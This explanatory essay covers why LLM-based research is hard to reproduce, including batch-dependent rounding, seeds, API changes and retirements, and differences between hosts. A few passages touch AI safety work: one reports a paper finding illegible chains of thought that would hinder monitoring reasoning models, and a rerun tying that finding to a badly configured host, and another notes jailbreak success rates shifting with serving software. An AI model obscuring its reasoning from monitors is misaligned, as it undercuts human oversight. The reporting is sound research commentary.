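*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) uses this formula for differences between types of GPU, and it also applies to differences between batches if the chances are independent. If each token has a one in 1,000 chance of changing, a three-token label changes 0.3% of the time and a 1,000-token essay 63% of the time. When a model writes out long reasoning before a one-word label, the reasoning is also likely to change, although different reasoning often leads to the same label.

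### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B at temperature 0, with a limit of 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Most of the variety arose later, among the 992. With batch-invariant software, all 1,000 texts were the same.

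The first split changed the wording but not the facts, since Queens is part of New York City. One prompt also can't show how often a study's results would change. Xin and colleagues provide better evidence, having given two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature 0 and changed only the load, sending 8 problems at a time, then 64, then all of them at once.

| | Qwen3-30B | Llama 3.1 70B |
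|---|---|---|
| Problems where the text changed | 790 (60%) | 484 (37%) |
| Problems where the final answer changed | 33 (2.5%) | 16 (1.2%) |
| Accuracy at the three loads | 93.7%, 93.9%, 94.0% | 94.7%, 94.9%, 94.6% |

These changes would hardly affect a study that reports only average accuracy. They matter more when a study depends on individual answers or compares the wording of texts.

When a model reasons at length, its score on a small test can vary widely with batch size and hardware. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 at temperature 0 on the 30 problems of a mathematics competition. Across 12 combinations of batch size, GPU type and number of GPUs, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, or nearly three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point. With 32-bit arithmetic, it fell to zero on the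 small set and 0.12 points on the large one.

### The fix and what it costs

Software is batch-invariant if it always adds a request's numbers in the same order, whatever the size of the batch. In the example with 1,000, 4, 4 and 4, it could always split the numbers into the same two halves, add each half and then combine the totals to get 1,010. This makes the result repeatable but not necessarily more accurate.

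The hardest part to make reproducible is attention, the step in which the model combines information from earlier tokens, because its sums get longer as the text does. Standard software may split a sum over 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 when the server is quiet and leave it whole when the server is busy. Thinking Machines Lab fixed the size of the pieces, so the same sum always has three pieces of 256 tokens and one of 232.

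Batch-invariant software is slower because it can't switch to the fastest method for each batch. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, a small Qwen model took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds with an improved one.

The two best-known open programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, both adopted the method, and users can turn it on with a single setting. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34%, compared with 61.5% for the improved version in the original post. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, its version is still in beta but works on many NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips, and its developers have tested it with models including Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, gpt-oss and OLMo 2. Earlier documentation required NVIDIA's H100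 generation or newer, so more university clusters can now use it.

The slowdown can be much greater on large models. Xin and colleagues ran two models, each on four GPUs, and measured the time per token. SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long as the standard setting, and vLLM's took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long. The largest slowdowns came from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing.

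Much of this slowdown may be avoidable. Xin and colleagues' own system, Detent, keeps the fast routines but stops the batch from affecting which one the software uses, and added only 4% to 17% to the time per token. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the shape of the batch constant and added 5% to 7%. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a repeatable shape. These are new research systems, and a team without a good engineer will find the built-in modes easier to use.

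Commercial providers have less reason than researchers to accept the slowdown that comes with exactly repeatable answers. A laboratory that labels posts overnight can often accept a job that takes ten hours instead of five. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for batch-invariant processing could cut the throughput of a whole batch by 56%, because every request in the batch had to use the slower routines. Some providers accept a seed with a request but promise only their best effort to repeat the answer. *LLM-42* proposes generating text at full speed, then checking the tokens of only those requests that need exact repeatability and redoing any that differ.

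For a small job, a researcher can keep the batch size at one by processing one request at a time on a private machine, and can switch off the reuse of earlier prompts. This leaves most of the GPU idle, so it is impractical for two million comments. Another option is 32-bit arithmetic, which needs about twice the memory and computation and makes changes very rare but still possible.

Seeds can still cause trouble in a deterministic mode. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* explains that the program uses the seed 42 for every request unless the user supplies another. If a researcher simulated 100 respondents by sending the same description of a retired teacher 100 times without setting different seeds, all 100 answers would be identical, even at temperature 1. Xin and colleagues also found that SGLang's seeded answers changed in all 20 tests where another request in the batch used temperature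 0 or top-p sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens. The answers stayed the same when every request used ordinary sampling. On a shared laboratory server, another user's settings could therefore change a result that should be repeatable.

### What one fixed seed cannot show

A seed that works perfectly repeats one set of random draws. If a simulated electorate supports a policy by 52% to 48% under seed 42, rerunning it with seed 42 gives 52% again, but seed 43 might give 47%. Repeating a run with the same seed shows that the program works as before, but it doesn't measure how much the result depends on chance.

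To measure that, a researcher runs the study with $k$ different seeds and computes the standard deviation $s$ of the results. The standard error of their average is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{k}}$$

*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) tested a model on 83 competition problems with three seeds and got scores of 66.0, 67.2 and 65.7. The average is 66.3 and the sample standard deviation is $s=\sqrt{\frac{(-0.3)^2+0.9^2+(-0.6)^2}{3-1}}=0.79$, so the standard error of the average is $0.79/\sqrt{3}=0.46$ points.

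Three seeds give only a rough estimate of $s$, so a 95% confidence interval needs a multiplier of 4.3 instead of the usual 1.96. The interval runs from about 64.3 to 68.3. With the same standard deviation, 12 seeds would halve the standard error to 0.23 and narrow the interval to about 0.5 points on either side of the mean.

At temperature 0, different seeds don't start different random draws, so running several seeds measures only leftover numerical noise. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) ran a model with three seeds at temperature 0 and found standard deviations below 0.5 points on all five tasks tested. It warns against using these figures to judge whether one model is better than another, since they leave out the main source of uncertainty, the choice of test questions. In a fully deterministic set-up, the standard deviation would be exactly zero, but as *Projected Distillation* (2026) points out,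 this would not show how precisely the test has measured the average.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two kinds of uncertainty. If $A$ is a model's score on question $x$ with seed $\epsilon$, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(A)=\operatorname{Var}_x\big(\operatorname{E}_\epsilon[A]\big)+\operatorname{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon(A)\big]$$

The first term is the variation between questions, which differ in difficulty. The second is the variation between answers to the same question. Running more seeds reduces only the uncertainty from the second term; reducing the first requires more questions. With 83 problems and a score of 66.3%, the choice of problems alone could contribute a standard error of up to 5.2 points, over ten times the 0.46 from the seeds. In a labelling study, the sampled posts take the place of the questions.

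More seeds are most useful for comparing two models on the same questions, because a hard question lowers both scores and much of the variation between questions cancels out. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem and no pairing by problem, a comparison can detect only differences of at least about 11 percentage points. Pairing the results by problem and averaging over many answers lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points. Giving both models the same seed does not have the same effect as pairing, since the same random draw selects different tokens when the models' probabilities differ.

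An average can also be stable when the individual answers are not. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models each multiple-choice question ten times and counted an answer as consistent if it came up at least nine times. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was consistent on 79% of the questions at a temperature of 0.3, but only 50% at a temperature of 1. Yet its overall accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point between repeats. The three larger models in the study were consistent on 87% to 99% of the questions. Inconsistent answers may be acceptable to a team that only wants the share of hateful posts, but a team that links each label to the person who wrote the post needs to know which labels are unstable.

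Researchers who train their own classifier or fine-tune a model face another source of randomness, the training seed, which affects things like the order of the examples. *Projected Distillation* trained a model three times by the same method, and the three versions scored 75%, 31% and 69% on the same test. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), variation between training runs was about twice as large as the sampling error from a test of 1,000 items. Sampling many answers from one trained model would not reveal variation between training runs.

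### Should researchers want deterministic models at all?

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* against making deterministic output the default. They say that a language model defines a probability for every possible answer, and that reporting one answer per prompt hides most of that information. They report that tests using a single deterministic answer overestimated how reliably models handled reworded prompts and underestimated how often they produced rare but dangerous answers.

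If a model gives a harmful answer to a request 1% of the time, a researcher needs to sample about 300 independent answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At temperature 0, the harmful answer may never appear, however often the researcher repeats the request.

This is a good argument against relying on one answer, but not against batch-invariant software. With that software, a researcher can draw 300 answers to the same question using seeds 1 to 300, and later regenerate any of them exactly. SGLang's documentation describes this use. Hydari and Iqbal recommend seeded runs for tracing the cause of a change, and many runs for measuring how a system behaves in use. Joshi and colleagues themselves accept that exact repeatability is valuable for debugging and for some scientific audits.

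Rounding noise is also a poor substitute for deliberate sampling, because how often each answer appears doesn't reflect the probability the model gave it. In the Feynman experiment, 992 answers had "Queens" and 8 had "New York City", but the model must have given the two tokens similar probabilities, since rounding can change the choice at temperature 0 only if they are nearly tied. Sampling at temperature 1 would have produced both often. The 992 to 8 split reflects how often the server's batches caused rounding that favored each token.

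Yuan and colleagues recommend several sampled runs with error bars if a team has the resources, and 32-bit arithmetic if it has to rely on one run at temperature 0. A safety researcher looking for rare harmful answers has reason to use many seeds with batch-invariant software. If seed 217 produces the only harmful answer among 300, the researcher can regenerate it, change one sentence of the prompt, and see whether the harmful answer disappears, knowing that other users' requests didn't cause the change.

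## Can a study run on a commercial API be repeated later?

A researcher with a saved model file and batch-invariant software can regenerate a single answer years later. Researchers can't do this with a closed model, because the provider chooses the serving software, decides which settings customers can change and eventually retires the model. If the original team saved the model's answers, other researchers can still check the analysis. They can also resend the requests until the provider retires the model, though some answers will differ.

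### The seed setting

OpenAI added a seed parameter to its API in November 2023, at first for two models. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) describes it as a best effort to make outputs consistent. In its demonstration, OpenAI asked GPT-3.5 Turbo five times for a short news item about a journey to Mars, with the seed at 123 and the temperature at 0, and got four different texts.

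Each answer also came with a system fingerprint, a code for the combination of weights, hardware and settings that produced it. OpenAI expected the code to change a few times a year. All five Mars answers had the same fingerprint, so a matching code doesn't guarantee the same answer. Researchers can still use a new code to tell that something on the server has changed.

OpenAI's demonstration doesn't establish its conclusion that the seed made the results "much more consistent". The seeded runs used a temperature of 0, while the comparison runs had no seed and a temperature of 0.7. Since a seed makes no difference at temperature 0, the lower temperature probably explains the improvement.

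In June 2026, OpenAI's *Advanced usage* still recommended the seed for "(mostly) deterministic" answers. By October, OpenAI had marked the seed "Deprecated" in its API reference, which usually means developers should stop relying on a feature.

### Settings that researchers can no longer change

Researchers who want stable labels have often set the temperature to 0 and fixed the seed. Some of the newest commercial models don't allow this. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, doesn't accept a custom temperature or return token probabilities.

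OpenAI had also blocked these settings on many earlier reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. However, in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users reported getting token probabilities from several models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 after switching reasoning off. Asking for the probabilities of alternative tokens sometimes caused a server error. One user suspected that the API accepted a temperature setting but ignored it. A team can test this by sending an open-ended prompt 50 times at temperature 0 and 50 times at temperature 1. If both sets of answers vary equally, the setting probably does nothing.

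Anthropic has gone further by making its newer models, starting with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, return an error if a request changes the temperature, top-p or top-k (how many of the most probable tokens the software can draw from). The *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out all three settings, and reasoning is always on.

According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, an API version dated October 21, 2026 removes the three settings for every Claude model, including older ones. The company's new programming libraries use this version by default, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. A script that labels posts with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at temperature 0 could therefore fail after a routine library update, even though the model is still running. To avoid this, the researcher would have to stay on the older API version.

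OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, ignores the temperature setting for Claude Sonnet 5 and returns an answer without an error to alert the researcher. A team could then report a temperature of 0 in its paper when the model had used the default.

Google has kept the temperature setting for Gemini models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes answers at temperature 0 as "mostly deterministic", with small variations possible. But when Google introduced Gemini 3 in November 2025, it advised developers to leave the temperature at 1 because lower values could cause repetition or worse answers.

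| Model and route | A request with temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, reasoning off | Accepted in users' tests, with some doubt about its effect |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not supported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, older API version | Accepted |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, API version of October 2026 | Error |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and later models | Error |
| Claude Sonnet 5 through OpenRouter | Ignored without an error |
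| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Accepted, with small variations possible |

The old rule never guaranteed identical answers on a shared server, and researchers can't follow it on GPT-6 Astra or the newest Claude models. Anthropic recommends using the prompt to guide the model instead, but a prompt can't turn off random sampling.

Researchers can still make labels more stable by asking for each one several times. Suppose a model labels a post "hateful" with probability $p$ and "harmless" otherwise, and the team takes the majority of five independent answers. The chance that the majority is "hateful" is

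$$p^5 + 5p^4(1-p) + 10p^3(1-p)^2$$

If $p$ is 0.9, the majority of five answers gives the more likely label with probability 0.991. Two single answers to the same post agree 82% of the time, while two majorities of five agree 98% of the time. The method costs five times as much and helps little with borderline posts, where $p$ is closer to 0.5. At $p=0.6$, agreement rises only from 52% to 57%.

Losing token probabilities also makes a study more expensive. A team that wants to hand-check every label with a probability below 0.8 could once read that probability from a single answer. Now the team has to estimate it by asking the model about the same post repeatedly, and 100 answers would measure a probability of 0.8 only to within about 8 percentage points.

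### What can change while the name stays the same

Some model names are meant to refer to different models over time. OpenAI's "chat-latest", for example, points to a recent model from ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced the name in May 2026 and had updated the model behind it three times by early October, so two papers that report using "chat-latest" in 2026 may have studied different models. OpenAI recommends other models for regular use.

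A dated snapshot is safer, but researchers can't always get one. In October 2026, OpenAI's reference listed a dated snapshot for GPT-5.5 but none for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6. The provider may not change a model that has an undated name, but the name gives later readers less information about which version a study used.

The service around a model can change too. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026, and three days later fixed a bug that had reduced their performance on images. It advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations. A team that classified hateful memes on September 23 could have got worse labels than a team that sent the same requests a week later.

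In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had added a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies text as machine-written, to the output of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had both been on the market for months. Many text watermarks influence which tokens a model generates. If this one does, a study of word choice should not mix text from before and after the change. The effect on one-word labels is probably negligible.

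Providers can also alter hidden instructions and filters. Such a change may explain why GPT-4.1's refusals of pages about Israel jumped in 2025. The API for Claude Fable 5.2 can pass declined requests to another Claude model, but this is optional.

Changes to default settings are easier to overlook. Anthropic's effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* reports that the default is medium, down from high on Claude Opus 5, while Claude Fable 5.2 uses high. A team that never sets the effort will therefore lower it by switching from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5.

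### When the provider retires the model

Closed models usually stay available for one to two and a half years. The table shows some recent and upcoming shutdowns from Anthropic's and OpenAI's schedules.

| Model version | Notice | Shutdown | Time since the date in its name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 (March 2024) | 60 days | April 20, 2026 | 25 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 61 days | August 5, 2026 | 12 months |
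| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 61 days | November 30, 2026 | 14 months |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6 months | December 11, 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 3 months | January 14, 2027 | 21 months |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 3 months | January 14, 2027 | 29 months |

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. Peer review often takes longer, so the model may be gone by the time a reviewer asks for another run. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster shutdown. However, it gave users of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months, without stating a reason in its schedule.

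These dates affect recent research. GPT-4o mini, which Selvanayagam and Kurti tested on memes, also shuts down on January 14. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the models in Yi and colleagues' study of villains, shut down in August. Anthropic guaranteed access to Claude Haiku 4.5, which Pipal and colleagues tested on voters' names, only until October 15, 2026, but it was still running in early November.

A model may stay available longer on one platform than on another, which can give a team more time to repeat a study. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but kept it in the API (OpenAI, 2026). Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they operate.

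When OpenAI retires a model, it also shuts down the versions that customers have fine-tuned from it. After January 6, 2027, even existing customers will no longer be able to fine-tune new ones through its self-service platform. A team that had spent months labelling examples to train a classifier this way would lose the classifier when the original model was retired, though it would still have the labelled examples.

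### Promises to preserve old models

Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It acknowledged that retiring models restricts research, but explained that the cost of keeping them available rises roughly in proportion to their number. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised the promise for going further than any other laboratory had, and called for practical ways to keep old models accessible.

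Anthropic has so far made one notable exception, Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but still offers through the API to people who apply. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that the company intends to approve requests liberally, but does not commit it to keeping every later model available after retirement. OpenAI tells customers that they may in some cases be able to arrange dedicated capacity through its sales team after a shutdown, but few university groups are likely to be able to afford this.

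Preserved weights are valuable because they make future access possible, but they can't help anyone check a published result until the company grants that access. Even then, an exact rerun would need the old serving software, hidden instructions and filters.

### An attempt to rerun published studies

In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025), Angermeir and colleagues examined 86 articles about language models from two major software engineering conferences held in 2024. Eighteen of the studies used OpenAI models and came with research materials such as code and data. Only five of the 18 were fit to rerun. Angermeir and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce any of the five, though two seemed partly reproducible.

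Most of the articles never reached the rerun stage, so describing this as 86 failures would be misleading. Five studies are too few to estimate a general success rate. Unusable materials were a large part of the problem, and they would also have stopped a rerun with a local model. The study had no comparison group of local models, so it can't show how much of the failure was due to commercial services. It does show that publishing some code and naming the model are often not enough to make a study repeatable.

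### Did ChatGPT get worse in 2023?

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) started the best-known dispute about drift. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at deciding whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that OpenAI had made the model less capable.

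Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* (2023) that a change in behaviour is not a loss of ability. Every number in the first test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When they tried composite numbers, the March version mostly called them prime too, while the June version mostly called any number composite, so neither was really doing the calculation. In the programming test, the June version had added formatting marks that stopped its code from running as it stood, but the test didn't check whether the code inside them was correct.

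Chen and colleagues later repeated the number test with equal shares of primes and composites, and accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, about the level of guessing. The June version was therefore worse at this task with that prompt, but this doesn't show a general loss of ability, since a different prompt might have restored the old performance.

A change in a model's behaviour can damage research that uses the model as an instrument, even if the model's ability stays the same. A program that expects one word will fail if the model starts adding an explanation, and a model that becomes more likely to answer "hateful" will raise the measured rate of hate. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that such changes cause problems for people who build on these services. Nobody can now settle the dispute with new tests on the standard API, because OpenAI's announced shutdown dates for both versions passed in 2026.

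### What a team can still save

A team can save the complete request, including the system prompt and every setting, and the raw answer. It should also keep the date and time, the model name in both the request and the response, the API and library versions, and any system fingerprint or token probabilities. These files belong on the team's own storage because a provider may stop hosting them. OpenAI, for example, scheduled its feature for keeping reusable prompts on its servers to close on November 30, 2026.

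Suppose a team publishes 10,000 posts with the model's raw answers. Other researchers can recompute the statistics, check how the team turned answers into labels, and hand-label a sample to measure accuracy. They can't regenerate the answers, test whether a slightly different prompt would have changed the result, label new posts with the same model, or confirm that the answers came from the named model.

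Social scientists already accept this limit for much of their data. Nobody can repeat a 1998 interview in the same circumstances, but researchers still reanalyse the transcripts. An archive of model answers can be just as useful if the study is about those particular posts. It is less adequate for claims about the model itself, such as how often it gives dangerous advice, because testing them requires new answers.

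The team can run the study several times while the model is available and archive the results, so that later readers can see how much they vary by chance. When the provider announces a shutdown, the team can also run the replacement model on the same posts to measure how the two models differ.

Long conversations are harder to archive. Claude Fable 5.2 returns blocks of reasoning that a program sends back with later messages, and these blocks work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one. If another laboratory replays a stored conversation from an unlinked account, Anthropic's API removes the blocks and still returns an answer, so the laboratory might not notice that the model's earlier reasoning is missing.

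### Detecting drift from outside

The most practical test for drift is to resend a fixed control set with every new batch, as Pozzobon and colleagues suggested for toxicity scores. The team first runs the set twice in the same week to learn how many labels change by chance. It then compares each later run with the first. Let $b$ be the number of labels that changed from "harmless" to "hateful" and $c$ the number that changed the other way. If only chance is at work, the two should be similar, and

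$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

should rarely fall outside the range from −2 to 2.

In an invented example, a control set has 500 posts. Between the two runs in the first week, 11 labels change to "hateful" and 9 to "harmless", so $z$ is 0.45. Three months later, 30 have changed to "hateful" and 8 to "harmless", so $z$ is 3.6. The service has almost certainly drifted, and the measured share of hateful posts has risen by 4.4 percentage points (22 of 500). A team that runs this test every week should use a stricter limit, such as 3, because a limit of 2 would produce two or three false alarms a year.

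The choice of posts affects what the test can detect. Results for borderline posts change first, so they give the earliest warning of drift, but they exaggerate its effect on the study as a whole. A random sample shows how much the drift matters for the study's overall results. A team can include both and analyse them separately.

Longer answers need a different comparison, because their wording varies from run to run even when the model is unchanged. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin collect many answers to the same prompts from two sources and test whether answers from the same source are more alike than answers from different sources. The same test works for comparing one service's answers on two dates.

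Token probabilities can reveal much smaller changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a test that repeatedly requests a single token and tracks its average log probability over time. The test detected changes as small as one step of additional training, at a fraction of the cost of comparing whole answers. It can't monitor models that return no token probabilities, such as GPT-6 Astra.

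These tests show that something has changed but not whether it was the weights, a hidden instruction, a filter or the numerical precision. A team can mix posts from different months before labelling them, so that any drift affects every month about equally.

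## Does an open-weight model make a study repeatable?

An open-weight model run by another company can give the same sentence different labels from one request to the next, even at temperature 0. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, tested the usual advice to choose an open-weight model and set the temperature to 0 for stable labels. They had eight models classify sentences from British party manifestos by ideology, 100 times per sentence. Requests sent through OpenRouter to 33 hosting companies, plus runs on the researchers' own hardware, produced about a million labels.

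The share of sentences that got the same label every time ranged from 26% to 92%, depending on the model. On the researchers' own hardware, every label repeated at temperature 0.

Requiring 100 identical labels is a strict test. If a sentence's label has a 1% chance of changing at each request, the chance of getting the same label 100 times is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. The low figures therefore don't mean that most single labels are unreliable. But staying with one host won't solve the problem, because for five of the eight models most of the variation arose within single hosts.

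*The benefits of open-source AI* (Blankvoort, 2026) calls researchers' own copies of a model a critical safeguard for reproducibility. Its example is Codex, a closed OpenAI model that nearly a hundred papers had used before the company announced its shutdown in March 2023. A saved copy does protect against such a shutdown, but the model file is only one of the things that determine an answer.

### What differs between hosts

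Hosts don't always disclose that they quantize a model. In the summer of 2024, *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 hosted versions of four Llama models with the weights Meta had published. Eleven gave detectably different answers. Only two of the nine companies disclosed any changes that could affect the output. Every version from Perplexity failed the test, while all those from Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed. (The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together.) These results are too old to show which hosts are reliable now.

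The program that runs the model can matter even more. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) changed only this program and kept the same weights, hardware and specified decoding settings. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved 78% of a set of school mathematics problems with the reference program but only 62% with Ollama, a popular program for running models on personal computers.

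Two hidden defaults explain most of that gap. Ollama added an extra start token to the prompt and applied a repetition penalty, which makes a token less likely once it has appeared. Removing the start token raised the score by 7 points, and switching off the penalty raised it by 12. The choice of program also changed the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training, by up to 8.9 percentage points. A safety researcher who tested two models with different programs could mistake such a gap for a difference between the models.

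Results can also vary because of the chat template, the script that puts a user's message into the format the model expects. The template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* describes tests that ran past midnight, in which up to 37.6% of the prompts gave different answers on different GPUs. The change of date caused all of these differences, but the researchers could easily have blamed the hardware.

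Batches also vary with other customers' requests, which changes the rounding and may explain much of the variation within single hosts. Finally, customers may not get the model they asked for. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) audited ten commercial services that pass requests on to other companies' models. Lin, Wan and colleagues report models being swapped without the customer being told, and models that retained less of a long conversation than they should have. They inferred the swaps from the answers, so they could have mistaken a badly configured model for a different one.

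### A safety finding that depended on the host

Some safety researchers hope to monitor models by reading the reasoning that models write before answering. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a 2025 NeurIPS conference paper, reported that DeepSeek's R1 and two other models often wrote nonsense in this reasoning, which would make them harder to monitor.

In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), the blogger nostalgebraist reran the R1 experiment with the paper's own code but a different host. The model answered 100 science questions three times each, and GPT-4o graded how illegible the reasoning was. The average score fell from 4.3 to 2.3. About 60 of the roughly 300 original answers had scored 7 or higher, while none in the rerun scored above 5.

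The model also got more answers right on the second host, 40.5% against 36.6%, which suggests that the first host had set it up badly. Both hosts appear to have used the same 8-bit format, so choosing a host by its stated precision would not have prevented the problem. The paper's author accepted that bad set-ups had contaminated the results, and regretted not testing the model's abilities on each host first. By then, OpenRouter no longer offered R1 from the first host, so nobody could repeat the original run there.

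### Checking which model a host serves

Researchers can check a hosted open-weight model more thoroughly than a closed one, because they can run the published weights themselves and compare the answers. Gao and colleagues' test starts with a simple measure of similarity, the share of positions at which two answers to the same prompt match. Let $\bar{k}_{PP}$ be the average similarity between two answers from the published weights, $\bar{k}_{QQ}$ between two from the host, and $\bar{k}_{PQ}$ between one of each. The distance between the two sources is

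$$D = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

If the host runs the same model, the three averages are about equal and $D$ is close to 0. If the averages are 0.30, 0.34 and 0.305, $D$ is 0.03. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights by about that much, as did GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model from a different company. Shuffling the answers between the two groups and recalculating $D$ shows how large it can get by chance.

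In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected a typical distortion, such as quantization or a watermark, 77% of the time. Checking a commercial host on one set of prompts cost less than a dollar.

Such tests can still miss small changes. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tried three methods on quantized models, and none reliably detected 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral. *Token Arena* (2026) compares each host's token probabilities on 1,024 prompts with a reference, usually the developer's own service, and flags hosts that score below a fixed limit. *API-TAIL* (2026) needs only one answer per prompt and works with ordinary prompts, so a team might be able to run it on requests from its own study.

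A host that passes a check may still change the model a day later, or send only some requests to a cheaper one. A team that must use a host can spread the check over the whole study. It should also mix its experimental conditions within each session, so a change of host affects all of them about equally.

### When a researcher's own hardware is not enough

Running a model on a private machine removes the outside host, but batching can still change the model's answers. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, Suzuki (2026) had models judge whether documents about blood glucose meters met official requirements. Each answer contained a label, a reason and quoted evidence. On one GPU with batch-invariant software, the open-weight Gemma 4 31B gave the same answer to each of 70 prompts in all ten runs over two days. With batch invariance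 off and eight requests at a time on the same machine, the text changed for 58 of the 70 prompts and the label for five.

Suzuki sent the same prompts to seven commercial models, each through two services. At least one label changed in 12 of these 14 combinations. Most did not allow temperature 0, so some of this variation comes from random sampling. Claude Haiku 4.5 did run at temperature 0. Within a day, its output text changed for 31 prompts through Anthropic's API but only two through Amazon's.

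A local model is usually, but not always, repeatable when it processes one request at a time. *BlockLock* reports that Qwen3-8B, running alone under greedy decoding, gave different texts for the same prompt until the researchers excluded some of the available calculation routines. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, traced random results in a quantized model to a routine that adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. The model's results repeated exactly with another routine.

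Moving to a different machine can change long answers a great deal. Yuan and colleagues compared the 7B version of DeepSeek-R1 with three other models on 30 competition problems, measuring accuracy and answer length. These are the standard deviations across the 12 combinations of batch size, GPU type and number of GPUs, in bfloat16.

| Model | Accuracy (percentage points) | Answer length (tokens) |
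|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B version | 9.2 | 9,189 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8B version | 4.6 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.7 | 211 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9 | 119 |

Of the four models, only the two DeepSeek models reason at length before they answer. Part of the difference in length comes from the token limits Yuan and colleagues set, which were 32,768 for the reasoning models and 2,048 for the others. With 32-bit arithmetic, every figure in the table falls to zero.

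Yuan and colleagues' remedy, LayerCast, stores most of the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It needs 34% less memory than full 32-bit processing, and fewer than 3.4% of answers differed between set-ups. Different GPU types still add numbers in different orders under LayerCast, so answers can still change, though rarely. *Accelerating the Mitigation* presents a stricter method, ReproFuse, which fixes the order of addition in the calculations that make up most of the work. The results of these calculations were identical on three generations of NVIDIA GPU, and the system ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. ReproFuse does not guarantee identical results for attention or some smaller steps.

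Yuan and colleagues' results are compatible with the perfect repeatability that Higton and colleagues found. Higton and colleagues repeatedly generated short labels on their own fixed hardware, while Yuan and colleagues generated long chains of reasoning on different machines. In a long answer, a rounding difference has thousands of chances to change a token.

In Suzuki's study of short answers, moving from one NVIDIA GPU model to another changed 34 of 776 labels, or 4.4%. Some changed because an earlier stage had selected different passages from the documents, but 30 labels also changed among the 650 cases with identical prompts. Two machines with the new GPU type produced identical results, and Cankaya likewise got identical results from different cards of the same type, rented from two companies. A team repeating a study therefore needs the same type of GPU but can use a different machine.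 Suzuki's study has a single author, who works at a company, and nobody outside that company has yet reproduced the work.

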